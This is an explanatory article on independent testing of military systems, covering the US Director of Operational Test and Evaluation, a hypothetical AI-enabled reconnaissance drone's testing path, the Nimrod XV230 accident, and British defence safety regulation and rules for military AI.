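# Independent testing of military AI and the reporting of anomalies

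## What is independent testing of military systems, and who does it?

Independent testing of military systems is testing by people who neither build a system nor buy it. They check whether a weapon, vehicle or piece of software works in conditions like those of real use. Armed forces want such testers because almost everyone else who knows a new system well benefits if it passes. The manufacturer earns money from sales. The programme office, the team that develops and buys the system, is responsible for its cost and schedule, and a failed test late in development adds expense and delay.

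The United States has the best-documented arrangement. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which now also refers to the office). Before that, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), troops received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and the rifle failed in combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) specifies who plans, runs, judges and reports the tests.

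### Developmental and operational testing

The contractor and the programme office run or fund developmental testing during design. They use it to find faults and to check that the system meets its specification, such as whether the engine delivers the thrust in the contract or the camera resolves a truck at the stated distance. Engineers control the conditions, repeat runs that went wrong and often operate the equipment themselves. Failures at this stage are useful and fairly cheap to fix.

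Operational testing comes later and checks whether the system does its job in the field. Typical military users operate equipment that matches the production version, under realistic combat conditions and against the kind of enemy they would expect to meet. Under the instruction, the contractor's staff may take part only in roles they would also fill on a real deployment. A company technician who will repair drones at a forward base may repair them during the test, but the engineer who wrote the software may not coach the operator.

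Developmental and operational testing overlap in practice, and the department wants them to overlap more. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposed greatly reducing, and perhaps eliminating, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and the office promised to overhaul the policy behind them. Sharing data saves time and avoids repeated runs. But a test flight with an engineer at the controls is weak evidence of how well a tired platoon will operate the same system, so earlier data can't automatically count in an operational evaluation. The 2024 instruction therefore requires operational testers to set criteria in advance for which earlier data may count.

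### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Testing means collecting data about a system, and evaluation means judging what the data mean. The milestone decision authority, the official with the power to move a programme into its next stage, then decides whether troops get the system. This official may field a system despite poor test results because the need is urgent or the old equipment is worse, or reject one with good results because it costs too much.

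US evaluators judge a system mainly on three qualities, and they also judge weapons on lethality. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Because this measure covers the unit as well as the device, a drone that identifies tanks reliably may still be ineffective if its crew cannot get the location to the artillery before the tanks move. Operational suitability is how well forces can keep the system in use in the field, given its reliability, maintenance, safety, supply and training needs. A drone that needs a specialist to recalibrate it after every landing is unsuitable for an infantry company. Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand an attack, including jamming or a cyberattack, and resume the mission. For example, a drone survives jamming if it loses its radio link, flies home and takes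 off again an hour later.

A system can pass on one of these qualities and fail on another, so DOT&E judges each separately. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, it found 4 of 11 systems operationally effective, 3 of 13 suitable and 6 of 12 survivable. The groups are small and not identical, so these shares are a poor guide to American weapons in general. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports that year, DOT&E had too little data to fully judge at least one of the qualities, which is different from finding that a system fell short.

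### The main American bodies

| Body | Where it sits | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | In the organisation that buys the system | Develops and buys the system; answers for cost, schedule and performance; tracks known faults |
| Service test agency | In each military department, under the service chief | Plans and runs operational tests and writes its own evaluation |
| Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessments (DTE&A) | Under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Guides and oversees developmental testing |
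| DOT&E | In the Office of the Secretary of Defense | Approves operational test plans for listed programmes, analyses the results and reports to the Secretary and Congress |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office | Under the same under secretary since August 2025 | Issues guidance on testing AI; also supplies AI tools to the forces |
| Milestone decision authority | In the acquisition chain of command | Decides on production and fielding |
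| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | In the legislative branch | Audits government programmes for Congress |
| Congress | Outside the department | Writes the testing laws, votes the money and receives DOT&E's reports |

DOT&E supervises only the programmes on its oversight list, which includes the most expensive programmes, those of high interest to Congress or the department, and those that provide a critical combat capability. The list shrank from 265 systems to 173 in the year to the end of September 2025, after a reorganisation that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an account of a GAO audit. For a programme that is not on the list, the service test agency's assessment may be the only independent one.

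The Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page describes DTE&A as a source of guidance, oversight and resources. Its parent office has more power over some of the largest programmes, whose developmental test strategies need the under secretary's approval. For the other programmes it oversees, the parent office analyses the test data and advises the decision authority.

Some of the names have changed recently. President Trump ordered the Department of Defense in 2025 to call itself the Department of War, although a formal change needs an act of Congress. A second order, in September 2026, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term marks no technical milestone. CDAO became the Super Intelligence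 Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Most of the rules still use the name CDAO. The office's job is still to get AI tools to the forces quickly, so it is not an independent tester in the way DOT&E is.

### One drone, from first trial to fielding

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone has a target recogniser, software that marks likely military vehicles in the operator's video. In this example, the drone's programme costs enough to count as a major defence acquisition programme, which automatically puts it on the oversight list. Many real small-drone programmes would cost far too little to qualify.

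The contractor first flies the system on its own range, in clear weather, with company pilots watching the screen. The recogniser finds tanks in scenery much like its training images. The results go to the programme office.

By then the programme office has assembled a working group that includes future users, the service test agency, DOT&E staff and AI specialists. The group writes a master plan that sets out what to test, when, with what resources and to support which decisions. Government developmental tests follow, and engineers discover that the recogniser labels farm tractors as missile launchers when the drone flies over snow. The programme office logs the fault, the contractor retrains the model, and the engineers test it again. Because the drone contains AI, the programme manager must also appoint a trusted agent to help identify the datasets for independent testing, presumably so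 that the contractor cannot train the model on the test data.

Next, the service test agency designs the operational test, including the terrain, the opposing force, the jamming and the decoys. It normally sends the plan to DOT&E at least 30 days before the test, which may not begin until DOT&E approves. DOT&E rarely refuses. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 plans and rejected one, though it often attached conditions.

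A platoon of ordinary soldiers then flies production-standard drones against that force. The recogniser handles the tractors, but the decoys set off so many alerts that the operators stop looking at the alerts. The drone meets its full specification, and the contractor's trials were unlikely to expose the problem because the company's pilots had only to watch one screen. The testers need DOT&E's agreement to depart from the approved plan, and if they lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

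The service test agency and DOT&E each analyse the data. The agency reports to its service chief, the programme office and DOT&E. DOT&E reports to the Secretary of Defense, the decision authority and the defence committees of Congress. For example, DOT&E might find that the drone is suitable but not effective where the enemy uses decoys, and recommend a filter for the alerts and longer training. The public could once follow such findings through DOT&E's annual reports, but the office took down its links to them in July 2026, and two members of Congress objected (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

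All this time the factory may have been building drones in small numbers, which is called low-rate initial production. A major programme may not go beyond this stage until DOT&E has delivered its report to the Secretary and the committees. The report does not have to be favourable. After a critical one, the decision authority can still order full production, or can send the drone back for repair and another test. The Secretary, as head of the department, can intervene, and Congress can question officials and withhold money. DOT&E cannot veto production, and its strongest formal power is over the test plan.

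Testing continues after fielding. Follow-on operational tests check repairs, upgrades and new missions, and the Department of Defense wants these tests to be more adaptable for systems that keep changing, including AI-enabled ones. The programme manager and the testers must also agree on triggers for re-evaluation, such as elapsed time or a change of environment. The concern is drift, which Alexander (2023) describes in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* as a change in a deployed model's behaviour that can occur when real-world data differ from the training data. The department's separate *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

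The drone could instead have been developed as a middle-tier programme, a fast route for prototyping or fielding that skips many of the traditional steps. The main operational test in such a programme is a demonstration, and its scope depends on what will happen to the system afterwards. If the system is going straight to the troops, the testers must plan the demonstration as rigorously as a full operational test. DOT&E checks the plan only if the programme is on the oversight list. Military Times reported that the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026.

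### Anomalies, deficiency reports and near misses

An anomaly is any behaviour in testing or use that differs from what was specified or expected, whether or not it caused harm. A deficiency report is a formal record of a fault, with a severity grade, that stays open until someone fixes the fault or accepts the risk. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The imaginary drone can provide an example of each. When it first labels a tractor as a launcher in testing, the mistake is an anomaly. It becomes a deficiency report when an engineer writes it up and the programme office enters it in the tracker required by the instruction, for discussion at regular review boards. If the drone made the same mistake on deployment, and a sergeant called off an artillery strike on a farmer at the last moment, that would be a near miss.

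Some anomalies come from the test equipment or simulations rather than the system being tested. A camera on the test range may fail, or a simulation may supply bad data. In the Department of Defense, a data authentication group examines anomalies in the system, instruments, test data and simulations before analysts use the results. Crews on operations have no such group and often no recording instruments, so anomalies in the field are harder to diagnose and more likely to go unrecorded.

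### The AI that armed forces use

The Pentagon defines AI broadly, as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence. Target recognition is the best-known military example. Maven, a flagship project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Autonomous vehicles are another example. When DOT&E looked for pilot cases for its AI testing work in 2023, Alexander's list included a light robotic combat vehicle and unmanned underwater vehicles.

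Decision-support software brings information together for commanders and staff. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence with command and control, and Vincent reports that its use surged across the military in 2026. Much of the rest is more routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists predictive maintenance, planning support and the matching of personnel to jobs by skill. The newest systems are agents, many of them built on large language models, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with less prompting from the user. GAO included agentic AI and automatic target recognition among the examples it examined for *Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2026 report on responsible use in the department.

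According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. The officials were still collecting information and thought the true total was probably higher. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so one product may account for several, and a maintenance forecast counts the same as a target recogniser. Comparing the 378 use cases with the 173 systems on DOT&E's list therefore does not show what share of military AI is under independent test.

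## What makes a military testing office independent?

Before 1983, the people who developed and bought American weapons also oversaw their operational tests. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) attributes the creation of DOT&E to reports of conflicts of interest in this arrangement. Tests were inadequate, and troops received new systems that performed poorly. GAO told Congress in 1989 that its 1983 review of tests run jointly by several services had found unrealistic conditions and poor analysis. GAO thought some of these problems may have arisen because the test programme was under the Pentagon's director of research and engineering.

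An officer who has spent four years keeping a missile on schedule can honestly believe that another trial in bad weather would waste money. Congress therefore gave the judgement to DOT&E, an office that would not have to answer for a late or expensive programme. GAO observed in 1997 that programme and service officials typically wanted less testing than DOT&E did and accepted more risk when deciding on production.

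The office's powers come from three sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Section 139 creates the director's position, section 4171 governs operational tests, and section 4172 governs live-fire tests, in which testers shoot real munitions at a system or use the system's own munitions on real targets.

### Appointment, removal and vacancies

The President appoints the director from civilian life and the Senate confirms the choice. The law requires the President to choose on fitness alone, without regard to party. A serving officer might later need a promotion from a service whose weapon had failed a test, but a civilian would not. The President may dismiss the director at any time but must give both houses of Congress the reasons, which makes a dismissal embarrassing.

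A fixed term would give the director more formal protection. In *DOT&E Leaders Speak Out About Past and Future Challenges and Priorities* (2009), Seglie recorded a panel where four past and serving directors discussed a five-year term. Philip Coyle, the longest-serving of them, wanted the law to guarantee at least five years. Others replied that a director's influence depends on good relations with the department's leaders, which no fixed term can secure.

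The director's post can also be vacant. The law took effect on 1 November 1983, but the first director, John Krings, took office only in April 1985. Going by the dates in DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present*, the office has spent about 9 of its 43 years without a confirmed director. The latest gap lasted 14 months. Raymond O'Toole became acting director on 10 January 2025, and Carroll Quade took over the duties on 28 May, the day after the Secretary of Defense ordered that year's staff cuts. A stand-in can do the director's work (Quade signed the fiscal 2025 annual report), but has not made commitments to senators at a confirmation hearing and is probably easier to replace, which matters most when the findings are unwelcome.

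Amy Henninger became the confirmed director on 23 March 2026. According to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*, she had been the office's first senior adviser for software and cybersecurity, and had also worked for the contractor SAIC and the AI company Soar Technology. The requirement to appoint "from civilian life" does not exclude people from the defence industry. A rule that did would exclude many of the people who understand the systems.

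### Direct access to the Secretary

The director may report views directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Otherwise a critical finding would have to pass through the officials responsible for the programme, any of whom could soften or withhold it. Section 139 also makes the director and staff independent of the under secretaries in charge of acquisition and research.

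An earlier version of the law was stronger. According to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director once reported to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress deleted that sentence in 1993 and added the present right to communicate in 1994. A director can use this right fully and still find the Secretary uninterested. The directors on Seglie's panel had each found one senior official who would listen, though not always the same one, and they thought small meetings often achieved more than formal reports. But Congress automatically receives the reports and gets no such account of the meetings.

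In December 2025 Congress required the director to ensure that operational testing is aligned with the objectives of the defence acquisition system and supports them. This duty appears in the current text of section 139, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The section still contains the independence clause, but a programme manager who wants a shorter test can now cite the new duty.

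### Access to test data

The director may see any records or data in the department that the director considers necessary, and may send observers to any operational test and the preparations for it. The services must report their results promptly. In 2018 Congress added prompt access to data on modelling and simulation, including the work to check that a simulation is valid. With these rights, DOT&E doesn't have to rely on a service's summary of its own test.

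The office still needs people to use its powers. GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987) found that the young office had observed only a limited number of tests and was not fully aware of the conditions that influenced results. For example, an analyst cannot properly interpret a report of 19 hits in 20 shots without knowing that every target flew straight and level.

Access can also fail for mundane reasons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes how a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. DOT&E's legal right to the data did not change during that time. The data were in a repository run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, and GAO asked whether the department needed its own repository. DOT&E had also lost some of the secure workspace its staff needed for classified programmes.

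### Approval of the test plan

DOT&E's power over test plans comes from section 4171 of the U.S. Code. The director must approve a major programme's test plan in writing, including the projected funding, and decides how many units the programme must buy for testing. The number matters because testing only two missiles, for example, cannot show whether the missile works nine times in ten.

GAO's 1997 report examined this kind of oversight in 13 weapon programmes. In eight of them DOT&E pressed for more testing, and in five it reached a different conclusion from the service's. For the Longbow version of the Apache helicopter, DOT&E insisted that a company of older Apaches take part in the same exercises. The Longbow recorded 300 instances of lethality and no cases of fratricide, compared with 75 and 34 for the older model. The extra testing helped the programme, because without the older helicopters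 nobody could have said how much better the new model was.

DOT&E objected to a plan that would have checked only whether a radar jammer for the F-14D fighter was compatible with the aircraft's electronics. The revised plan added 18 flights to measure whether the jammer helped the aircraft survive. DOT&E also forced tests of mass parachute drops from C-17 transports flying in close formation, which confirmed that the aircraft had operational limits. At the time of GAO's report, the Army had still not approved such drops.

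The 13 cases have no comparison group, so they cannot show what the services would have done without oversight. GAO also noted that it could not quantify the deterrent effect of oversight. Still, the cases give fairly good reason to think that who controls the test plan affects what the test can reveal.

This power covers major defence acquisition programmes and any others that the director designates as major for the purpose. The director can therefore include a cheap but dangerous system, or leave it out when overstretched. The oversight list shrank in fiscal 2025, which required no change in the law. Military Times notes that middle-tier programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some tests. GAO reported this concern and asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight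 of these programmes.

Congress had already made a large exception to DOT&E's power to approve test plans. Section 218 of the defence act of December 2025 creates an alternative route for new programmes relating to software and certain hardware, and for any others that the Secretary designates. These programmes do not have to hold an initial operational test, and DOT&E may not demand a particular test plan or approve one in advance. In exchange, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to all raw test data and evaluates the programme throughout its life. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the text of the section.

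For software that changes every few weeks, a steady supply of data may well be more useful than one large test. But DOT&E will see only the data that somebody chose to collect. If nobody flies the reconnaissance drone against decoys, DOT&E will not learn how its operators cope with them, even with complete access to the data. The director can identify the gap as a deficiency in the test strategy, but cannot require a decoy trial before the program goes ahead.

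### Reports on a weapon and on the year

After the operational test, the director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or design documents does not count as an operational test. Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but cannot change the report. The department may not make the final decision on full-rate production until the congressional committees have the report.

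The department can buy a system and give it to troops before the decision on full-rate production. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1994) criticised it for using low-rate production to buy weapon systems prematurely. GAO pointed out in 1997 that DOT&E had to report before full-rate production, but not before the forces fielded a system. Congress partly closed this gap in 2006. The director must now report as soon as practicable after the department decides to use a system or release procurement money early, so troops may still have the weapon before anyone has read the report.

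Live-fire testing has its own rules in section 4172 of the U.S. Code. Testers must attack a vehicle loaded with the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in combat, and must give priority to assessing likely casualties among its users. They must do so early enough for engineers to correct the design before full production. DOT&E monitors and reviews this work, but the law requires the Secretary, rather than DOT&E, to report on it to Congress. The Secretary may also waive the full tests as unreasonably expensive and impractical, after certifying this to Congress and explaining how else the department will evaluate the system. In wartime the President may suspend the requirement.

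DOT&E's annual report covers programmes across the field and goes to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. It must assess the year's waivers and departures from test plans, so a committee that might overlook one skipped trial can notice when many programmes skip the same kind. Congress nearly let the requirement lapse. In 2016 it gave the report an expiry date, which it postponed twice and removed in December 2021.

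DOT&E's annual report is due by 31 January, but the one for fiscal 2025 is dated March 2026. The office also missed a deadline to explain to Congress how its reorganisation had affected testing, and had still not done so by May. The statute sets no penalty for a late annual report, but each month of delay makes it less useful to committees preparing a budget.

### Contractors, staff and money

Besides keeping company engineers away from the controls, the rules bar a contractor that helped develop or build a system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance in its operational test. DOT&E also may not hire advisers who worked on the system, unless the director finds in writing that there are sufficient steps to keep them impartial. The department's inspector general reviews every such waiver.

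These limits are useful only if the government has enough experts of its own. The directors on Seglie's panel were appalled by the decline of the developmental testing workforce, which had left the government dependent on contractors' data. They wanted at least enough knowledgeable staff to tell whether a contractor was competent. In December 2025 Congress authorised DOT&E to use federally funded research centres for planning, analysis and report writing, and told the Secretary to provide the money.

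The programme under test pays for the tests, so every additional flight that DOT&E requests reduces the budget of an office that may not want the flight. The director partly offsets this by approving the funding in the test plan, but has no comparable control over DOT&E's own budget. The law already required "sufficient professional staff" but gave no number, and it did not prevent the 2025 cuts. Congress responded by making the Secretary responsible for requesting enough money. It also protected seven test activities, including the cyber assessment programme, from reductions until 30 September 2027, although the Secretary can still reduce one after sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

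### The power to report and the power to stop

DOT&E can stop a test by refusing to approve the plan. A major weapon may not legally enter full-rate production before it completes its initial operational test, so a refusal can hold up the whole programme. This lets the director resist a worthless test. If a weapon fails an adequate test, however, the director reports the failure but cannot stop the department from building it.

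Early experience suggested that reporting alone had little effect. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six weapon systems and found that DOT&E had some influence on testing but very little on major production decisions. GAO also warned that test findings tended to be more favourable than the weapons' performance in combat was likely to be. By 1997 it had a much better opinion of the office, and called its independence and its authority to report directly to Congress the foundation of its effectiveness. But it still concluded that DOT&E could not ensure that only proven systems reached the full-rate production decision. In 2009 former directors complained that many programmes entered full production without a finding that they were effective and suitable, and that the office had to repeat the same recommendations every year. Former directors might be expected to want more influence for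 the office, but GAO's findings support them on this point.

There are good reasons to hesitate before giving the director of a testing office a veto over production. Somebody has to compare a flawed new weapon with the older one that troops would otherwise carry, and a test result does not settle that comparison. A director who could block production would share the blame for shortages and delays, and would be pressed to bargain, perhaps by accepting a weak result in return for promised repairs, which would make the office's reports harder to trust. Seglie's panel considered a narrower proposal, a more formal role for DOT&E in deciding how to slow defence spending, and none of the four saw it as a clear way forward. One worry was that programmes would become more reluctant to let the office in early. A veto would also give less protection than it appears to, because the President can dismiss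 the director.

Because the office has no veto, its influence depends on the people who receive its findings. A Secretary who has the report cannot plausibly claim ignorance of a fault it describes, and Congress can withhold money. The panel thought the protection of testing might well rest with Congress, which had defended the testing organisations when it knew about a problem. The committees can act on a finding only if it reaches them in time and they read it.

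### Early involvement and the risk of closeness

Programme offices have long complained about DOT&E. In 1993 an advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that the office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail, limited the services' discretion and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. The next year, the department proposed legislation to reduce the office's powers. GAO opposed it, arguing that the problems were perceived rather than documented, and the proposals failed.

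The complaint that outside testers know too little is harder to dismiss. They understand a system less well than its designers, and they often arrive when changes have become expensive. The directors estimated that the cost of discovering a problem rises about tenfold with each phase. They also recalled a mistake of their own with the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Testers had concentrated on its ability to ford water and had never tested a configuration with a guided anti-tank missile, because the vehicle's role changed after fielding. The panel suggested that testers perhaps needed more time with the eventual users before settling on a plan.

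The usual answer is to involve the testers earlier. In 1995 the Secretary of Defense introduced measures to do this and to combine developmental and operational tests where possible. In December 2025 GAO was still recommending that the department require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies. DOT&E now wants operational testers to work with programme managers early, so that the requirements are testable and faults are found while they are cheap to fix. When this works, the final test should produce few surprises. The directors recalled that the operational test of the F/A-18E/F fighter was straightforward because the developmental testing had been thorough.

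However, early involvement makes it harder for testers to remain outsiders. Suppose a DOT&E analyst joins the drone's working group two years before the operational test and recommends a filter to reduce false alerts. If the operators still ignore the alerts after filtering, the analyst has to report that their own recommendation failed. Section 139 bars the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice, but an adviser can also become attached to a design. The analyst may also hesitate to criticise colleagues whose cooperation they will need on the next programme.

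In 1997 GAO listed trends that might challenge DOT&E, including the office's membership of working-level programme teams, the closer integration of developmental and operational tests, and a decline in resources for oversight. GAO described a risk and did not claim to have measured a loss of independence. Fewer resources make the risk worse, because joining programmes early takes more staff time. The directors warned in 2009 that the service test agencies did not have the staff for it. An analyst with too many programmes may have to rely on the programme office to explain what happened in a test, even if the law guarantees access to every record.

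## How does Britain separate testing, safety regulation and accident investigation?

Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E. The teams that buy military equipment also arrange much of its testing, and independent scrutiny comes mainly from safety regulators and accident investigators. Both work for the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the military commands and the buying organisation. Britain built this system after an aircraft fire killed 14 people in 2006. The ministry and its contractors had missed several chances to prevent the fire.

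### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, warnings showed a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. The fire breached the pressure hull within a minute. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday call, but all 14 people on board died.

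A military board of inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had most probably collected in a bay near the starboard wing, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws from three periods. The original builder fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

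FlightGlobal reported that the RAF had admitted that flight tests of another Nimrod version in the mid-1980s identified the risk of fuel reaching the hot pipe, and that nobody had corrected it on XV230's fleet. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

The aircraft's safety case was the best opportunity to prevent the accident. A safety case is a type of assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

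BAE listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73. But it left 40% of the hazards on its list "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many. The project team accepted the work without reading it carefully and later rated H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ approved it without reading any of BAE's reports. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The team finished it in March 2005, four months after the rupture on XV227, so it still had time to reconsider the duct.

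Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He had the benefit of hindsight, but BAE had listed the hazard, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the fire. He found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes some of the causes that lay higher up in the ministry. In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people. Defence staff dismissed the warnings as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A defence review that year began a long series of cuts and reorganisations, and the logistics organisation responsible for the project team had to reduce its costs by 20%.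 The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety also disappeared. The leader of the project team told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of supervision above him.

Haddon-Cave treated these pressures as a partial explanation but not an excuse, and singled out ten people for significant criticism. His inquiry had no statutory powers, was based in the ministry's premises and used some of its staff, but in practice it was far more independent than QinetiQ, which had the title of independent adviser.

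### The regulators and the investigators

At the inquest into the deaths, the coroner recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the standard that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. But he too wanted stronger outside control and proposed a single independent authority for military airworthiness.

In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave noted that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included the new Military Aviation Authority (MAA) and a system of duty holders, who are named people responsible for the risk to life from an activity. Under the Ministry of Defence's *MAA charter*, the authority was "independent and autonomous" but remained part of the ministry.

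In April 2015 the ministry brought the MAA and its other safety regulators together in the DSA. The Ministry of Defence's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today* traces this change to Lord Levene's 2011 report on defence reform. The air and land accident investigators moved under the DSA's Director General at the same time, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Formation of Defence Safety Authority*. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch (DAIB) now investigates accidents across defence.

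The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) requires the Director General to be a three-star military officer, such as an air marshal, and the Secretary of State for Defence confirms the appointment. The Director General answers to the Secretary of State through the Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, but may go directly to the Secretary of State if normal processes fail to resolve a safety concern. The charter has no safeguard comparable to the American requirement that DOT&E's director be a civilian confirmed by the Senate. A Secretary of State can also amend the charter without new legislation.

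The Director General appoints the regulators for each field, who can order people to stop an activity. In the year to March 2026, the MAA issued a notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026). A unit can appeal such an order through a process the Director General runs. Compliance can be slow even when nobody appeals. The regulators had 35 enforcement actions open at the start of the year, added 20 and closed 11. Many of these actions concerned fuel and gas installations, where repairs take a long time to design and fund. One Navy support organisation has had an improvement notice open since 2021.

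The investigators, by contrast, can only make recommendations. Under the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations*, a unit telephones the Defence Accident Investigation Branch after a serious accident or near miss, and the head of the branch decides whether to send investigators. They write a short report, which the Director General uses to decide whether to hold an inquiry and what kind. A service inquiry has a legal basis and a panel drawn from across the armed forces. A non-statutory inquiry may need only one investigator, who cannot compel civilian witnesses to give evidence. Neither assigns blame, which should make people more willing to talk about their mistakes.

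Each recommendation has an owner, who must send evidence of what they have done. Only the Director General can close a recommendation, which helps prevent organisations from declaring their own problems solved. The number of open recommendations fell from 467 to 394 over the year to March 2026, though the total does not measure how dangerous the remaining problems are.

Britain separates safety regulation and accident investigation more fully from the military commands than from each other. The same Director General oversees the regulators and decides whether to hold an inquiry into an accident they might have prevented. In British civil aviation, by contrast, the accident investigators are separate from the regulator. If the Director General declines to hold an inquiry, the military commands can hold their own, but they may also have reasons to avoid one.

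### What the British rules require for AI

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers target recognition, autonomous vehicles, planning tools and language models for personnel work, but not low-risk office software. A cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

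Risk owners, who answer for the risks of using a system, must judge whether the evidence for it is good enough. Each major organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to check that its projects have proper assurance. All had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal. Each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. Most of this review therefore takes place inside the organisation that develops or uses the AI. The directive recommends an independent check for large projects and those with significant ethical risk, but does not require one.

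Every use of AI gets a rating for ethical risk, which includes physical harm and unreliability. Projects with minor or moderate risks can get approval within their own organisation. Major risks go to a senior committee, and severe or critical ones go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too confident in its safeguards could therefore rate a dangerous system too low for senior officials to review it. The Nimrod team made a similar mistake when it rated H73 as tolerable.

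The testing rules are more demanding. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification. A different team uses the verification data to check the finished model. After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones. If a contractor retrained the reconnaissance drone to stop mistaking tractors for missile launchers, for example, the testers would have to confirm that it could still recognise tanks. But the directive does not require the verification team to come from outside the company that built the model.

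If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the Ministry of Defence requires its users to withdraw it until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". The directive does not specify who decides when a commander and a technical specialist disagree about whether the system has exceeded those limits.

The public text also sets no separate procedure for reporting AI incidents, although it refers to unpublished policies on raising ethical concerns. Staff would presumably use the ordinary safety systems, which record aviation incidents in a database called ASIMS and most others in one called MySafety. Units must also notify the DAIB of serious incidents. A British unit that almost shelled a farmer because of the drone's mistake would have to notify the DAIB, because someone narrowly escaped death. If the drone mislabelled a tractor and nobody came close to harm, the unit probably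 would not have to. The Defence Safety Authority sorts notifiable events by type, such as aviation accidents, fires and near misses, and has no category for AI. Anyone looking for a pattern of AI faults may therefore have to rely on how the person reporting each event described it.

Some of the later guidance is available, including an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* from the ministry's Defence AI Centre. It sets out how developers should design AI and produce evidence for it, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI developers.

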